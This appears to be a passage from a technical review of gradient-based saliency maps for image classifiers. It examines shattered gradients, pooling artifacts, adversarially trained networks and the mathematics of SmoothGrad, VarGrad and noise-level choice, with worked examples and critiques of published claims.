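A single kink can reverse an attribution without any shattering, as the toy function with three units showed. Removing kinks does not guarantee stability either. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(kz))/k, is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its slope is continuous everywhere. But with k = 100, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while z moves by only 0.044, so any larger step across the corner changes the slope about as much as it would in a ReLU.

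A speckled map is not itself evidence of shattering, although visual noise and instability can occur together. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) derives a formal link between fine spatial detail in input gradients and the sharpness of the network's function. Testing for shattering requires comparing the maps of nearly identical images. If the speckle is in the same place in both maps, it has another cause, and averaging over nearby images will not remove it.

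### Measurements in trained networks

Samek and colleagues fed a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier without skip connections, consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and plotted the score for "barbell" together with its gradient. The gradient changed much faster than the score, which makes an explanation hard to trust. Smilkov and colleagues had reported similar fluctuations in the derivatives for a single pixel. However, the VGG-16 example is only one video, and consecutive frames differ by more than an imperceptible change. A gradient can also vary much faster than the score without being close to white noise.

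Research on adversarial attacks provides a more direct measure. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) tracks the cosine similarity of input gradients under random noise while a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10. A similarity of 1 means that noise doesn't change the gradient's direction, while shattered gradients would have a similarity near 0. Adding noise to the training images increased the similarity, but cutting out patches, pasting in patches from other images, and blending two images did not. The gradient's stability therefore depends partly on training, so a theory of random weights cannot fully explain it.

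The usual argument for shattering in trained networks, which Balduzzi and colleagues and the review by Samek and colleagues both mention, is that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but this is the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialised networks the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Specially chosen weights can produce exponentially many regions. For example, a network with only 3n + 4 units can compute a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, but adding a little noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth.

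Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% accuracy and counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started at about one region per unit, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, never moving far from its initial value. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the distance from an input to the nearest region border first grew and then shrank, which matches this pattern.

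These counts weaken the argument from exponential growth, but they do not rule out shattering. If the 24-layer toy network had one kink per unit, all between −2 and 2, it would still have almost 19 kinks between neighbouring grid points. Real inputs are also very close to borders. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest border was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For three layers of 64 units, that is at most 0.008. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with values from 0 to 1, this distance is a change of 0.0003 per pixel, far less than one grey level.

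However, crossing a border switches only one unit and may hardly change the gradient. Counting borders does not measure how much the gradient changes over a step too small to see, which is what matters for an explanation. The evidence for trained networks supports the claim that gradients are less stable than predictions, but it does not establish that gradients are nearly uncorrelated between images that look the same, which is what "shattered" ought to mean.

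### Pooling and strides

Residual networks give another reason to doubt that shattering explains most of the speckle. In theory, their gradients shatter much less than those of networks without skip connections, but their saliency maps are noisy too. *Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this noise to the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers.

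Fourier analysis separates the coarse patterns in a map from the fine ones. In a Fourier analysis averaged over 1,000 images, maps based on gradients contained more fine detail than maps from methods that only alter the input and record the output. Within a ResNet50, the share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. On the backward pass, the position that held this value receives the entire gradient and the others receive nothing. In a window of four pixels, an incoming gradient of 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, whereas average pooling would give each pixel 0.25. Strided convolution, which moves a filter by more than one pixel at a time, can create a regular pattern in the gradient. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If all its weights and incoming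 gradients are 1, the resulting gradient alternates between 1 and 2.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the gradients contained clearly less fine detail, and a VGG-16 network behaved similarly. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same trend as the trained one, which suggests that the architecture causes it. The striped pattern from strides would occur even in a purely linear network, where the gradient is the same for every input.

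Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's fine detail carries information by removing it and using the remaining gradient to predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and much better than with shuffled or random gradients. They then built a filter called FORGrad, which removes detail above a cut-off chosen for each network and attribution method. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, FORGrad raised a faithfulness score based on adding and deleting highly ranked pixels from 0.18 to 0.28. Another fidelity score barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39.

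Some of the improvement is expected, because the researchers chose the cut-off that maximised the first score, although they did so on separate images. The detail they call an artifact still measures sensitivity correctly, since a network with max-pooling responds more to the pixel that the pooling selects than to its neighbours. The filter helped less on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, so pooling is unlikely to explain the noise in every network.

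### Irrelevant features that pass through

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) criticized researchers for building attribution methods on unverified explanations of the noise. They listed three: the scattered pixels truly matter to the network, the gradient is discontinuous, or the score is saturated. (Saturation can at most explain why important pixels are dark, not why unimportant ones are bright.) They hypothesized instead that ReLU networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. Any feature that produces a positive signal passes through a ReLU whether or not it helps the decision, and its gradient then passes back through the same ReLU.

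Kim and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can highlight something uninformative. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. Test accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were non-zero on the patch. They took this as evidence that the maps are untruthful.

I̶n fact the experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

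The patch contains no information about the class, but the trained network may still respond to it. If changing the patch changes the score slightly, a non-zero gradient there is accurate, and the flaw is the network's sensitivity to the patch.

Two further observations fit the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images with the objects outlined by hand or mask, and found that switching off activations on the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than switching off those on the background. Yet the network appeared, by eye, to keep both kinds of activation about equally often. In a larger network, Inception V4, background gradients were fairly small in the upper layers but grew as they travelled back towards the input.

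Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, lets the gradient pass back through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. They evaluated it by replacing the pixels that a method ranks highest, retraining the network, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.5385 for Rectified Gradient, 0.5408 for gradient × input, and 0.5568 for the plain gradient, which did no better than a random ranking (0.5562). Rectified Gradient had a much clearer lead when they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, scoring 0.3382 against 0.4438 for a random ranking, where lower is again better.

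These results suggest that the method is useful for discarding unimportant pixels, but they only weakly support the hypothesis behind it. Deleting small contributions at every layer will remove speckle from a map regardless of what caused it.

### Cleaner gradients from adversarial training

Changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed makes it easier to identify what causes noisy gradients. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020), the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look less noisy and are more concentrated in particular places than those of ordinary networks. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) describes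 a different training procedure that also makes gradients fluctuate less.

Adversarially trained networks are also closer to linear around each image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares the loss at a point between two noisy copies of an image with the value predicted by linear interpolation. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the squared error was about a hundred times smaller for two robustly trained networks than for an ordinary one, so the typical deviation was about ten times smaller. Part of this difference may reflect a flatter loss, because halving all the slopes of a function also halves its deviation from a line.

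Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. They motivate the approach with a bound on curvature. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), the gradients at x and x′ differ by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

so a less curved function has a more stable gradient. The bound needs a second derivative, which a ReLU lacks at its kink, so it does not strictly apply to the ResNets in their experiments. It is better read as a motivation than as an explanation of the results.

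The researchers trained three versions of each network: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps, and adds them to the originals. They used a small LeNet for Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They averaged the attribution scores over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

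The table gives the results for plain gradients, in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with smoothing. The Gini index measures how strongly a map concentrates on a few pixels. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in a map with the change in the logits, and lower values are better. ROAD measures faithfulness by removing highly ranked pixels, and higher values are better.

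| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, especially on the two datasets with small images. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image without changing the prediction, and smoothing reduced these changes further. Architecture alone cannot account for the noise in the maps, because the ordinary and adversarially trained versions have the same layers, ReLUs and pooling. Nor can training alone, since an untrained ResNet50 already shows the fine patterns that Muzellec and colleagues describe.

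ROS got worse under adversarial training, which Bhusal and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between sparsity and stability. It may instead have worsened because adversarial training makes a network's output steadier. The logits then change less, and because ROS has that change in its denominator, it can rise even if the map is no less stable. Smoothing reversed over half of the worsening on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For plain gradients, the Gaussian version never beat the ordinary network, though mean and median filters did on ImageNette, with ROS values of 2.52 and 2.55.

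Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from all three versions to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students rated how sufficient the explanations were at 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Their ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so they trusted the ordinary networks least, although these were the most accurate. When they compared the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. The students could judge only how the maps looked, since they had no way to see what the networks relied on.

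Accuracy falls considerably, by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and almost 30 on ImageNette with smoothing. The study also covers only convolutional networks and fairly small datasets. A more basic limitation is that any remedy that changes the training produces a different network, which may rely on different features. The new network's cleaner map cannot explain a decision the original network already made.

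## What SmoothGrad computes

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input. It has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of copies n. To explain the score f of one class at an input x:

1. Choose σ, usually as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest possible input values.
2. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ. Each entry comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
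3. Add each noise vector to x and compute the gradient of f at the resulting copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

The class stays the same for every noisy copy, even if the network would classify some of them differently. Other attribution methods can replace the gradient in step 3. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines the same average for any attribution method, and Smilkov and colleagues also tried it with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

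### The 2017 experiments

Smilkov and colleagues motivated SmoothGrad with a plot of the gradient at one pixel. They took an image and gradually added a single noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01. The final image looked the same as the original, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. The plot shows these derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, so the changes were considerable even relative to that entry.

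The main experiments used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. Judged by eye, noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the best balance between a sharp map and keeping the structure of the image, although the best level varied by image. More copies gave smoother maps, with little visible change beyond 50.

The researchers then inspected a random sample of 200 images and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two recognisable objects, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and judged that SmoothGrad separated the objects better. They ran no quantitative test, arguing that there was no ground truth for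 comparison.

This is good evidence that people find the maps clearer, but fairly weak evidence about why. The plot covers one pixel along one line, and its fluctuations are at a much finer scale than the one SmoothGrad averages over. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended noise is plainly visible and 10 to 20 times stronger than the noise in the plot. Smilkov and colleagues also mentioned another possible cause, that noise affects some textures more than others.

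### The exact gradient of a blurred function

Backpropagation already gives the gradient of f exactly, so SmoothGrad cannot be a better estimate of it. What it estimates is the gradient of another function, the average score over all noisy copies:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + e) · p_σ(e) de

where E is the average over the noise and p_σ is its Gaussian density. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution of f with a Gaussian. If x moves by a tiny step h, the score of each noisy copy changes by ∇f(x + ε) · h, so the average score changes by the average of these amounts. Therefore

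∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as n grows. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves this identity. It holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks because the networks are continuous, their gradients are bounded, and random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. It can fail for functions that jump. For example, a step from 0 to 1 has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so its average slope is zero, but the blurred step slopes upward.

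The three-unit function 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), whose slope drops from 2 to −1 at x = 1, shows the effect on a single kink. A ReLU with its kink at b is on in a share Φ((x − b)/σ) of the noisy copies, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The smoothed slope is therefore

2·Φ(x/σ) − 3·Φ((x − 1)/σ) + Φ((x − 2)/σ)

With σ = 0.1, the slopes at 0.99 and 1.01 become 0.62 and 0.38, instead of 2 and −1. The attribution is stable, but the original function doesn't have either slope anywhere. Blurring also changes the function's values, for instance from 2 to 1.88 at x = 1.

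Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, show that the average is an unbiased estimate whose limit depends on the shape and width of the noise distribution. *AdaptGrad* (2024) draws the same conclusion about σ. A larger n therefore makes the estimate more precise, but it does not bring the result closer to the original network or correct for an unsuitable σ.

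The blur applies to the function f, over the space of possible images, not to the input image or the attribution map. It does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. If f is linear, f_σ equals f, and SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient.

### Filtering out a ripple

A function with one input shows what the blur removes. Let

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The graph of f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Differentiating the sine term multiplies its amplitude by 1000.

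Averaging over noise replaces cos(1000x) with the average of cos(1000x + 1000ε). The noise is symmetric, so the sine terms in the expansion cancel, and the average of cos(1000ε) for Gaussian noise is exp(−(1000σ)²/2). The smoothed slope is

1 + 10·exp(−σ²·10⁶/2)·cos(1000x)

| σ | Factor on the swing | Range of the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.61 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.14 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
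| 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.005 | 0.000004 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Each ripple is about 0.0063 long. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation somewhat smaller than that removes the ripples almost completely and leaves the trend unchanged.

SmoothGrad changes the scale at which the sensitivity holds, and whether the ripple counts as noise depends on the size of the step in x. From x = 0 to x = 0.001, f rises by 0.0094. The raw slope of 11 predicts a rise of 0.011, which is close, while the smoothed slope of 1 predicts only 0.001. From x = 0 to x = 1, f rises by 1.008. The smoothed slope predicts a rise of 1, which is nearly right, while the raw slope predicts 11, about eleven times the actual rise.

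Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the general case in the language of signal processing. Differentiation amplifies a component in proportion to its frequency ω, and noise suppresses high frequencies, so the combination is a band-pass filter, which favours a middle band. For signed SmoothGrad the combined weight is ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which peaks at ω = 1/σ. (These frequencies describe how the score varies as the input changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.)

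Changing σ moves the band, which can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose the example has a second feature, z, so that the score is x + 0.01·sin(1000x) + 2z. At x = 0, the raw gradient is 11 for x and 2 for z. With σ = 0.005, it is 1 for x and 2 for z. Each ranking is correct at its own scale, so readers need to know σ to tell which scale a published map describes.

The example also casts doubt on the idea that 50 copies are enough because the map stops changing there. At σ = 0.005, the slopes at individual noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 7. The standard error of their average over n copies is therefore about 7/√n, which for 50 copies is about 1, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Real networks may be much less extreme, but a map can stop changing visibly long before its values for single pixels are reliable.

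### Absolute values, squares and variances

The convolution identity averages signed gradients, so positive and negative values can cancel. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents this, and the result is no longer the gradient of the blurred function. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average, but note that only the signed version satisfies the identity. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does not cause this problem.

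Two variants replace the signed average with a different statistic. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared gradients. It did not appear in the 2017 paper, but *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that it is the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives an early definition and credits Jaime Smith with the idea.

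Since a variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, the three scores are linked for every feature:

SmoothGrad-squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

Suppose three features have the following gradients at four noisy copies.

| Feature | Gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 5, −5, 5, −5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

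SmoothGrad ranks the features A, C, B. SmoothGrad-squared ranks them B, A, C, and VarGrad ranks them B, C, A. Feature A, whose gradient varies least, is first under SmoothGrad and last under VarGrad.

You can't always tell from the name which computation someone ran. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-squared as the square of the average, which would give 9, 0 and 4 here. Squaring the average preserves the order of the absolute SmoothGrad scores, so this version only adds contrast to SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad as another estimate of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model. A linear function is a counterexample, because smoothing doesn't change its gradient, while VarGrad is zero for every feature.

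On the ripple function with σ = 0.005, SmoothGrad gives 1, the average absolute slope is about 6.4, SmoothGrad-squared gives 51 and VarGrad gives 50. Averaging squares does not filter out the ripple, and the trend contributes only 1 of the 51. This conflicts with Mehrpanah and colleagues, who recommend squared gradients and give a formula in which noise suppresses the high-frequency part of squared gradients too. Their formula multiplies the spectrum of the function by that of the noise, which is valid for the signed average but not for an average of squares. The squared score is stable, at 51 for every x, but it mostly measures the size of the ripple.

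Real networks may be similar. Hooker and colleagues found that for many images the mean gradient appeared to be much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which would explain why SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad maps look so alike. Both methods did far better than plain SmoothGrad when the researchers removed highly ranked pixels and retrained the network. If that result reflects the original network, the pixels whose gradients vary most are often the informative ones, which is hard to reconcile with treating the variation as meaningless.

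### Noise and saturation

SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood, so one might hope that it also repairs saturation. In the two-input network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), both gradients at (1, 1) are zero. Each derivative is 1 where i₁ + i₂ is below 1 and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed gradient is therefore the probability that noise pushes the sum below 1. The sum of the noisy inputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of σ√2, so this probability is

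Φ(−1/(σ√2))

| σ | Smoothed gradient of each input | Expected copies out of 50 with a non-zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 12 |

At σ = 0.2, or 20% of an input range from 0 to 1, a run with 50 noisy copies will return exactly zero about 99 times in 100. The noise must be about as wide as the whole range to capture much of the slope, but noise that wide produces copies unlike any real input.

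SmoothGrad recovers more of the gradient at inputs just past the kink. At (0.6, 0.5), where the sum exceeds 1 by only 0.1, noise with standard deviation 0.2 gives each input a smoothed gradient of 0.36. In general, if the sloping region has a straight boundary at distance d, SmoothGrad recovers a fraction Φ(−d/σ) of the slope, which is 16% when the boundary is one standard deviation away and 2% when it is two away.

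SmoothGrad restores less of the gradient when more features are redundant, because independent noise rarely lowers several features together. If the network is extended to ten inputs, all equal to 1 and each sufficient to saturate it, noise of σ = 1 restores a gradient of only 0.002, compared with 0.24 for two inputs.

The same difficulty arises with photographs. Darkening an image lowers all its pixel values together, and in the 2016 measurements on GoogLeNet, the scores of most images levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels whose values, between 0 and 1, have a root mean square of 0.5. Darkening it to a fifth of its brightness moves it about 155 along a straight line in pixel space. Noise of σ = 0.15 moves each copy about 58, but in a random direction, and its typical movement along the darkening line is just 0.15. This shows only that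 noise doesn't move the image along that line to where the researchers found the slope. Noise could still take the network off its plateau in another way, for example by spoiling local features all over the image.

At some flat spots, such as the top of a symmetric peak, the averaged gradient is zero for any noise level σ, because the slopes on the two sides are equal and opposite. Mehrpanah and colleagues note more generally that averaging gradients over noise centred on the input cancels the contribution of the part of the function that is symmetric around it. The toy dataset of Baehrens and colleagues, in which the middle of three clusters forms its own class, gives roughly this kind of symmetric peak.

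Too much noise can also make the smoothed gradient far too large. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the slope is 0.034, and smoothing multiplies it by exp(12.5σ²). At σ = 0.5 this gives 0.77, not far from the function's rise of 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. At σ = 1 it gives about 9,000, because the average is dominated by a few noisy copies of the input with negative x, where the function is very steep.

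Noise averaging therefore helps with saturation if the input lies within about one standard deviation of the noise from the sloping region and the slopes there do not cancel. Even then, the result measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. SmoothGrad has no reference input and does not satisfy completeness, so any match between a score and a feature's contribution is a coincidence.

If the score is a probability, the softmax factor p(1 − p) also weights the noisy copies unequally. The map then mainly reflects the copies with p closest to 0.5, which is another reason to use the logit.

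### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that it does not. They expanded the gradient at a noisy copy as a Taylor series around x. Odd powers of the noise average to zero and even powers remain. With one feature, the result is

SG(x) ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

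Seo and colleagues saw the plain gradient and a series of higher derivatives here, but no term for a smoothed gradient. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient but adds higher derivatives to it, and conjectured that these might be connected with good explanations.

The expansion is correct for sufficiently smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow, because the smoothed gradient is the sum of the whole series. In the ripple example, with u = σ²·10⁶/2, the series multiplies the swing by 1 − u + u²/2 − u³/6 + …, which equals exp(−u), the factor by which noise shrinks the swing. At σ = 0.005, individual terms grow to about 30,000 before shrinking, yet they sum to about 0.000004. No single term does the smoothing, and stopping after the first few would give a meaningless result.

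The series can also fail for ReLU networks, because every derivative beyond the first is zero inside a linear region. It therefore predicts that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient at any noise level. For the two-input network at (1, 1), it predicts 0, but the true value at σ = 1 is 0.24. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are not smooth enough for their theorem, but reply that networks and smooth functions can approximate each other. However, functions that are close in value can have very different gradients. The ripple function stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope differs from the line's by up to 10.

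*SmoothHess* (2023) notes that blurring a ReLU network with a Gaussian makes it differentiable any number of times. It estimates the blurred network's second derivatives from gradients at noisy copies of the input, and uses them to measure how features interact.

Their other claim, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, is true only in a limited sense. Adding a linear function to f changes the gradient by the same amount everywhere and leaves VarGrad unchanged. But VarGrad is the variance of nearby gradients, so it still depends on them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* repeats the claim about VarGrad, and a 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, repeats both claims without comment.

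### A straight line fitted to noisy copies

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a more useful account of what the scores mean by relating them to LIME, a popular explanation method that runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. They study a simplified version, C-LIME, which draws the copies from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They prove that, with enough copies, C-LIME's coefficients equal the SmoothGrad scores.

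The argument has two steps. First, when the noise in each feature is independent, the least-squares coefficient of feature i is the covariance between the output and that feature, divided by the variance σ². Second, Stein's lemma states that for Gaussian noise this covariance equals σ² times the average derivative. In one dimension the lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density is −e/σ² times the density itself:

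E[f′(x + ε)] = E[f(x + ε)·ε]/σ²

The right-hand side requires only the function's outputs, not its gradients. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the resulting estimator as unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original.

The plain gradient is therefore the slope of the best-fitting line in an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and SmoothGrad is the slope of the best-fitting line over a Gaussian cloud of width σ. This explains the results above without appealing to noise. A line fitted to the ripple function over a wide enough cloud has slope 1. A line fitted around (1, 1) in the two-input network is flat, because the output is 1 at nearly every point. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to local fits, that all the samples may land in the flat region, thus applies to SmoothGrad as well. The equivalence does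 not extend to standard LIME, which also weights the copies by distance, discretises the features and limits how many it uses.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ in how many copies they need to give stable results. Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound for SmoothGrad that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while their bound for C-LIME has an extra factor equal to the number of features. This difference is plausible because each gradient gives SmoothGrad a number for every feature, while each output gives C-LIME only one number. In tests on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

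### Stability, and what kind of speckle disappears

The same theory explains why SmoothGrad maps change less between similar inputs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input a small distance changes the smoothed gradient by at most that distance times a constant proportional to G/σ. (They give the constant as G/(2σ), which is slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at the kink.) Wang and colleagues derive another bound for functions whose output never exceeds F in absolute value, with a constant of at most 2F/σ². Doubling σ halves the first bound and quarters the second. Both bounds apply to the exact average, and using a finite number of copies adds sampling error.

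Wang and colleagues also tested stability against adversarial attacks, searching for small image changes that would alter the attribution but not the prediction. They used 500 images from CIFAR-10, 500 from a flower dataset and 1,000 from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a version with uniform instead of Gaussian noise resisted these attacks better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on most measures.

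Wang and colleagues credit Dombrowski and co-workers with an earlier explanation of this robustness for networks with one hidden layer. Replacing each ReLU with a softplus, which has a rounded corner, gives a plain gradient close to the SmoothGrad result for the original network. This happens because noise smooths the abrupt change in a single ReLU's slope into the S-shaped curve Φ(z/σ), and the slope of a softplus has nearly the same shape. In deeper networks the noise is no longer Gaussian when it reaches the later layers, so the match is less close, but the convolution identity still holds.

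None of these accounts establishes that the speckle in ordinary saliency maps comes from rapidly fluctuating derivatives. Averaging can also reduce some of the speckle that Muzellec and colleagues traced to the architecture. Suppose max-pooling compares two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.52. With noise of σ = 0.15, the brighter pixel still has the higher value in only 54% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad divides the gradient almost evenly between the two. The stripes from strided convolutions are harder to remove, and in a linear network averaging leaves them unchanged.

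## What noise averaging costs and what it changes

### Choosing the noise level

Averaging gradients over noise gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, so the noise level σ determines which function a SmoothGrad map describes. If σ is too small, the erratic fluctuations remain, and if it is too large, the smoothing also flattens important slopes.

A function of one input shows both effects. Let f rise with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.2 and stay flat everywhere else, with a fine ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x), added. In the table, the ripple's effect on the slope has its own column, and the last two columns give the smoothed slope without the ripple.

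| σ | Swing from the ripple | Slope at x = 0.1 (on the rise) | Slope at x = 0.3 (on the plateau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ±6.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.003 | ±0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At σ = 0.001 the ripple still dominates the trend. At σ = 1 the ripple is gone, but the two points get the same score, even though one is in the middle of the rise and the other is on a flat part. A wide range of σ between these values works well, because each ripple is about 0.006 long and the rise is 0.2 wide. If a network's meaningful variation were on the same scale as its fluctuations, no σ would separate them.

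Results on real datasets vary widely. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) found no σ that gave a sharp map on CIFAR-10 with either of two networks. On MNIST, the best σ was 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images.

That second figure is a concern for anyone who judges σ by how the map looks. If G is the length of the network's largest gradient, moving the input by a distance d changes the smoothed gradient by at most about 0.8·G·d/σ. Two MNIST images of 784 pixels are typically no more than about 40 standard deviations apart, so at that σ their smoothed gradients for the same class differ by at most 3% of G. Unless the smoothed gradients are very small, the map hardly depends on the input digit. It may clearly show what the network associates with the class, but it doesn't explain any particular prediction.

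In their axiomatic treatment of gradient smoothing, Zhou and colleagues choose σ by rule instead of trial and error, so that a given share of the noise, 90% or 95%, stays within a distance r of zero. Here r is the largest value in the dataset minus the mean. For 95%, this gives σ = r/1.96. ImageNet pixels, after the usual rescaling, run from −2.12 to 2.64 with a mean near 0, so σ is about 1.35, or 28% of the range. For 90%, σ is 34% of the range. Both are well above the 10% to 20% that Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye.

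The rule is usefully explicit, but it uses only the pixel values. It would give the same σ for a linear network as for one with violent fluctuations, so it doesn't show whether the blur has removed anything important. The shape of the noise seems to be a minor choice by comparison. Zhou and colleagues tried five shapes, and the resulting maps all scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on how well they locate objects, compared with 0.64 for the plain gradient.

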